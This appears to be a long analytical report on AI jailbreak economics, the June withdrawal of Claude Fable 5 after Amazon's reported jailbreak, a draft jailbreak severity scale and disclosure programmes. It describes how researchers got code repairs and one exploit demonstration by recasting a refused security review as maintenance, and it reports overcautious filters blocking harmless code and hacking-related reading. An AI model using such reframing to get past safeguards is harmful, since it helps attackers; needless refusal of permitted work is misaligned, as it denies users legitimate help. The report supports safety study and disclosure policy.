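An attacker pays for the search once and can use the result until the developer fixes the weakness. A $14,000 search spread over 1,000 uses costs $14 per use. The attacker also pays to run the model each time. AISI's average attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 in tokens, which the table adds to the search cost per use.

| Uses before the fix | Search cost $58 | Search cost $14,000 |
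|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68 per use | $14,010 per use |
| 10 | $16 | $1,410 |
| 100 | $11 | $150 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $24 |

A single attack on the better-defended product costs about 200 times as much. Over 1,000 uses of the jailbreak, the total cost is only 2.4 times as high, because each use costs the same on both products. If the developer finds and fixes the jailbreak after ten uses, most of the difference remains. A slow fix can therefore undo much of the benefit of making jailbreaks hard to find.

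Gleave and his co-authors write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Someone who finds a weakness in another company's model may have nobody obvious to tell, which presumably gives attackers longer to use it.

Attackers can also share the cost of finding a jailbreak. If someone posts one online, others can use it without paying to find their own, but the developer can see it too. Someone who quietly sells it to twenty buyers for $700 each recovers $14,000, with less risk that the developer will quickly fix it. FAR.AI's prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, so they don't account for attackers who buy one instead.

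### The weakest model

An attacker who can't get past one product's safeguards can try another. FAR.AI concludes that safety across the industry depends on the least protected leading model that attackers can reach. In its July figures, an attacker willing to use any of the four models could jailbreak one for $58. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would not have changed that.

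This argument assumes that the weakest model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, and Grok 4.5 may well have been. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, from the security company F5's research group, F5 Labs, gave it 53.8% for average capability, not far below Fable 5's 59.9%. On F5's separate security index, Grok 4.5 had the lowest score, 45.2, while Fable 5 scored 98.0. The capability score is general, so it doesn't establish that Grok 4.5 was nearly as good as Fable 5 at hacking.

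Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a clearer test of the assumption because government testers measured its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, so jailbreaking it took effectively no effort. But K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average with their system-level safeguards off. Someone who needed that ability would still have had to get past a stronger model's safeguards.

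K3 was more useful against easier targets. It completed AISI's simulated corporate attack, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, the same result OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. Ten attempts are too few to call the two models equal. Still, an attacker targeting only small, poorly defended networks would have had little reason to spend six hours, or $14,000, jailbreaking a better model.

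The effort that matters is therefore the effort needed to misuse whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, and it differs from one kind of attack to another. Strong safeguards on the leading models make the most difficult attacks harder but may do almost nothing about simple ones. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

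AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October with a plan to release the weights. The model's refusals were easy to defeat. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when attacked. How much an attacker gains by bypassing the refusals depends almost entirely on how much hacking ability Moonshot actually removed and whether users can train it back in.

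Which model is weakest can change within months. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives Grok 4.7 a security score of 93.3, more than double Grok 4.5's. F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, so its scores don't show what a jailbreak of Grok 4.7 would cost, but July's $58 figure is probably a poor guide. Newer versions don't always score higher, though. Grok 4.5 scored well below Grok 4.3's 70.3.

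### Who can pay

A price of $14,000 would put off most hobbyists, but it is trivial for a state, and a ransomware group could recover it from one victim. It is also less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give the amateurs in their example safety case.

Suppose 1,000 hobbyists would spend up to $100 on misusing a model, 50 other people would spend up to $10,000, and five would spend up to $1 million. Raising the price of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,000 would stop all but the last five. Whether that removes most of the risk depends on what each group would do with the model. If the hobbyists would have broken into poorly protected small businesses, the higher price prevents a lot of damage, provided they can't do the same with an open-weight model. It does little to prevent an attack on a power grid, because the five who can still pay are also the most likely to have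 the skill and patience for one.

Account bans could also make a search more expensive, but Gleave considers them weak at present because resellers make it cheap to get a new account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account, which would make replacing one more expensive without requiring users to prove who they are. With a $100 deposit and a ban after every 50 failed attempts, a search that took 5,000 attempts would cost an extra $10,000, which a well-funded group could still afford.

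## When a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5 and severity scales

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after the US government learned of a reported jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July. The government and Anthropic disagreed about the jailbreak's severity, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

### The launch claims

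Anthropic says that its staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* collects the results Anthropic published. A private bounty programme received 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks. 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days, but it was working against an earlier version of the safeguards.

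Those hours are less reassuring than they seem, partly because both companies and the public bounty participants attacked the weaker Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards. AISI tested the final version only briefly, yet made the most progress. On launch day its red-team lead, Davies, announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's claim was accurate, but AISI might well have found a universal jailbreak with a few more weeks. Anthropic itself expected somebody to find one eventually.

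### The withdrawal

The report that alarmed the government came from Amazon, whose cloud service also offers Claude models. According to a Wall Street Journal story cited by SiliconANGLE, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials by phone that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks.

Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei had declined. A source in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the company dismissed the government's concerns. Another source, close to Anthropic, says that the first call included no details,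 only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Much of this is compatible, since Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model that quickly and still been willing to fix it.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes applying such controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

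Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison (2026) used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, and the queries stopped working at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

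The legal route was surprising because the president had signed an executive order on testing advanced models only ten days earlier. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing system. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

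### The return

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 back to "certain trusted partners". In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks. The product with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to a small group the government had approved. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

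By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the withdrawal is harder to explain, but the only public account of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's.

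The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the fix, a new filter, rejected more of programmers' harmless code, and that users had already found the model too restrictive at launch. An IBM security researcher had complained in June that Fable 5 wouldn't even read a blog post if the subject was remotely connected to hacking.

### What the government was worried about

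The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported Lutnick's stated fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the Reuters story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

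An unnamed official gave Axios a different emphasis, saying that another company had claimed a jailbreak and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If the aim was to gain time for defenders, the details of the jailbreak hardly mattered. Almost any doubt about the safeguards would have been reason enough to wait, and patching one technique wouldn't have removed that doubt.

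Officials made a much stronger claim to Fox Business. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, the public had access to something close to an unrestricted Mythos 5. The officials did not name the other five companies or offer evidence that outsiders could check.

Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that if this were generally treated as grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, every leading developer would have to halt new releases. AISI's findings support the second point, since by the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

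### Was it a bypass?

The most detailed public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but produced repairs when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing those repairs, in several steps and partly by hand.

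Moussouris says this is "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. That is a good argument about whether Fable 5 should have been blocking such work, but it doesn't settle whether the researchers got past a block. What they did was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word. The product declined their request, and a different approach got them much of the same information, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

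Anthropic accepted this by 30 June, when it sorted jailbreaks into three groups. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which are mostly harmless and which the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor group.

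One of Amazon's results does not fit that group well. In that single case, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work, but writing exploits is in the high-risk category that Anthropic meant Fable 5 to block. A demonstration for one simple flaw may do no harm, but it looks like a small failure of the main safeguard and not just an intrusion into the margin.

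### How far did it reach?

"Narrow" is a fair description of what Amazon demonstrated. The technique did work on several flaws, including planted ones that the model could not have read about, so it was not limited to one piece of code. But all the work that Moussouris and Anthropic describe is of one general kind. Neither mentions Fable 5 moving through a network, evading detection or combining exploits, which an attacker would need for a serious operation.

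AISI's jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps using tools, which appears to go further than what Amazon found. Anthropic had published AISI's result in the system card on launch day. As far as the public record shows, the government acted on Amazon's weaker finding, although some early news reports assumed it had acted on AISI's.

### What did it add?

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from testing other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. A Chinese intelligence officer could therefore have got the same output from Kimi K2.7 without an Anthropic account.

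The comparison is limited because Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, all of which weaker models could solve. It therefore can't show how much of Mythos 5's ability the technique would have released on harder targets. To find out, someone would have to apply the technique to a demanding benchmark such as ExploitBench and compare the score with Mythos 5's. OpenAI ran this kind of test on CyberGym with the best jailbreak it had found of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's account doesn't report one. The account supports the claim that the technique did not expose any unique abilities, but not the stronger claim that it could not.

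Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good".

That goes too far, because Mythos 5 was about ten times as successful as Opus 4.8 at producing working exploits in the Firefox test, and Anthropic says that no other model is as effective. The signatories' claim that other commercial and open models could do the specific work described in the jailbreak reports was better supported. Both they and Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, but Anthropic's case depended on the safeguards working, while the signatories implied in their letter that it wouldn't matter very much if the safeguards failed.

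### Who could use it?

Anyone with a Fable 5 account could have tried Amazon's technique, which took little skill until the manual steps at the end. The order excluded people by nationality, which is only loosely related to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to comply selectively, it would have cut off a Canadian on its own safety team but not an American criminal.

Export controls make more sense against the threat in Lutnick's letter, a foreign intelligence service. But such a service could presumably get an American account by theft or through an intermediary. The worldwide shutdown stopped everyone, but it also ended all lawful uses of the model, the great majority of which had nothing to do with security.

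### The claims of wider jailbreaks

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that the evidence consisted of screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt. The security writer Bruce Schneier treated the matter as settled in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), writing that the restriction on cyberattacks had been "bypassed within days".

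Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. That is plausible, because the product sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and users may not notice which model wrote an answer. Anthropic said the other answers contained general information that was already public. It also said that the method bypassed the model's own refusals but left the separate classifiers in place, and that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone circumventing the safeguards to get seriously dangerous content.

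Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek cites no independent test of either side's claims. In June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with high-risk activities, which would exclude the minor jailbreaks it recognised later that month. The hacker may have had a minor jailbreak by the later definition. The published screenshots, as SecurityWeek describes them, don't show a long attack with tools, and the claim about five other companies has even less public support.

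### A scale for severity

For about twenty years, software security has had a common scale for such judgements, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives a flaw a base score from 0 to 10, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage that would do. Scores fall into five bands, from None to Critical. A flaw with no impact scores zero, however easy it is to exploit.

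In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks. It grades them on capability gain, scope, and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match those in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft that Anthropic published in July after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The CJS draft shows in more detail how such a rating can work.

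The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with the same names as the bands in CVSS. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain (the draft's name for uplift), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A jailbreak scores higher on ease of weaponisation if an attack takes less work, and higher on discoverability if the technique is easier to obtain.

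If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, which the draft calls "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level but not lower it. For example, the assessor may raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a severe, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix the weakness soon.

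Capability gain has no equivalent in the CVSS base score, which doesn't depend on what other tools the attacker has. Because a jailbreak's rating depends on those tools, it can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the severity of a Fable 5 jailbreak would drop that day, possibly to zero. A developer's record could then look better even though attackers in general had become more dangerous.

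### The Fable 5 report on the scale

The following scoring is only an illustration. It applies the July draft to two accounts of the June jailbreak, Anthropic's and the one officials gave to Fox Business.

| | If Anthropic's account is right | If the officials' account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models produced the same results | Very high, because attackers could use Mythos 5's full abilities |
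| Breadth | Limited: several flaws, one kind of work | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate: a simple request, then manual work | Unknown |
| Discoverability | High | Probably high, if six companies found it within days |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | High or Critical |

The two sides could agree on almost everything else and still end up at opposite ends of the scale, because a zero for capability gain makes the other scores irrelevant. An assessor who thought Amazon's technique gave even a slight advantage, perhaps by saving a novice some time, would also have to count breadth, ease and discoverability, and the total could rise quite sharply. It is hard to tell from a few easy flaws whether the gain was small or zero, so a scale that depends so heavily on that difference needs a harder test than the one in Amazon's report.

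During the dispute, the press described the technique in enough detail for anyone to try it, which would have raised its discoverability to a full score by 15 June. Fable 5 was offline at the time, so the publicity did little immediate damage, and Anthropic had its new classifier ready before the model came back.

Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. If so, the draft would allow an assessor to raise the level of any similar jailbreak that scored above zero. The new classifier partly refutes her, since it stops the reported technique nearly every time. But it does weaken the model for defenders, as she predicted, and the 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of presenting the same work.

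### When withdrawal would make sense

A severity level doesn't determine what to do about a jailbreak. Even for the worst class, such as one that somebody is using to cause devastating damage to a power grid, Anthropic promises in its June proposal only to begin preliminary mitigations immediately. The proposal has no level at which the company would take a model down.

Withdrawing a model stops every attack through the product, but a less drastic measure might also work. Anthropic could have widened the classifiers until they sent almost everything related to security to Opus 4.8, as it already did with biology. This would have inconvenienced programmers, but hospitals could have kept using the model. Withdrawal is easier to defend if a jailbreak gives attackers broad abilities they can't get elsewhere, if the technique is spreading, and if no change to the safeguards can stop it in time.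 On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not meet the first condition and probably did not meet the last.

Officials did not have that evidence in order on 12 June. The head of one of the world's largest cloud companies had told them that a very capable hacking model was leaking. If they could not check this, a short pause would have been a reasonable precaution. But the most useful check was to run the same code through other models, which should take only hours, and Anthropic reported the result of such a comparison in its statement about the order. It is harder to see why Fable 5 needed to stay offline for more than two weeks, unless the government had evidence of something worse or, as the official told Axios, wanted time to strengthen its own defences.

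The terms of the return suggest that there was nothing much worse than the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic trained a classifier against that behaviour. If officials had still believed that users could reach all of Mythos 5's abilities, blocking one technique probably wouldn't have satisfied them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research, so the negotiations may have been about more than the jailbreak.

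In August, five senators asked the administration to explain its rules (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their letter requests criteria that distinguish isolated jailbreaks, flaws a developer can repair, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk, and it asks the administration to treat comparable companies consistently. The distinction is useful because each problem calls for a different response. A developer can patch a flaw in the safeguards. If the model is too dangerous to offer behind any existing safeguards, patching one jailbreak after another won't help, and the government should say so before the release.

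### Who assigns the score, and what stays secret

No neutral party published an assessment in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic tested its own product and chose the outside expert who reviewed the report. Amazon, which sells access to the model, found the jailbreak and then helped draft the scale. Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

The government may not have been neutral either. Anthropic was suing it over a Pentagon blacklisting, and Kahn cites an Axios report in which an official objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted, asked whether national security was really the reason for the decision.

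Companies have a reason to give low scores. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, which Gleave wrote with the research manager Rich Barton-Cooper, points out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testers, and that the rubrics they use to grade jailbreaks are often private. They suggest that finders should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and that developers should publish how often their leadership overrules the expert. The July draft's ban on lowering a calculated level offers some protection, but a developer can still give capability gain a low score before the level is calculated.

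There are good reasons to keep the working details of a jailbreak private until the developer has fixed it, but they don't apply to the score, the list of models used for comparison or the reasons for a withdrawal. Anthropic published its comparison without revealing anything that would help an attacker. The Commerce Department could have released a similar summary of its own evidence, which might have ended the dispute about "full cyber abilities".

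A severity scale can also make a developer's claims harder to interpret. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This rules out less than "no universal jailbreak" would, though readers may take the two to mean the same thing. A universal jailbreak that was hard to find and awkward to use might rate only as High.

### How a finder reports a jailbreak

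Kahn found it unclear when Amazon had first told Anthropic. Amazon could telephone the Treasury Secretary, but most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts, and their options depend on the subject and the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks on biological, chemical and nuclear topics. A finder has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and accept the company's grading. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it opened after the suspension, pays nothing, but anybody can submit without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference in openness better than the severity of the risk does.

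Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI gives an email address for jailbreak reports instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. People who find jailbreaks may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies and the usual promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

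Smaller companies are often no better prepared. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Under this system, the US government would still have heard about Amazon's finding, but someone with no stake in Fable 5 would have graded it first.

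### Where the comparison with software bugs breaks down

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *From bugs to bypasses* presents its 2025 work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how much of existing vulnerability disclosure practice would carry over to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two organisations started from the NCSC's toolkit for software flaws and added what AISI had learned from testing safeguards and judging a public competition to attack AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought bounty programmes like OpenAI's and Anthropic's could help in much the same way as disclosure does for ordinary software, partly by keeping safeguards effective after a model's release.

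The benefits seem to carry over, because a developer can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. The comparison starts to fail with repairs. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code usually removes that flaw for good, and the program works as well as before. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 made the product worse for honest users, and the company had to measure the result as a percentage. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

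A software flaw is also normally limited to one product, whose maker can fix it. A universal jailbreak may work on models from several companies, with different safeguards and different ideas about what to block. In May, after AISI's results for GPT-5.5, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

This makes it hard to decide when someone who finds a jailbreak may publish it. The usual compromise for software flaws is to wait a few months, until the maker has released a patch and most users have had time to install it. A jailbreak that affects four companies remains dangerous until the slowest of them has responded. If it also works on an open-weight model, people will keep running copies that no developer can patch, and delaying publication further won't reduce the risk from those copies.
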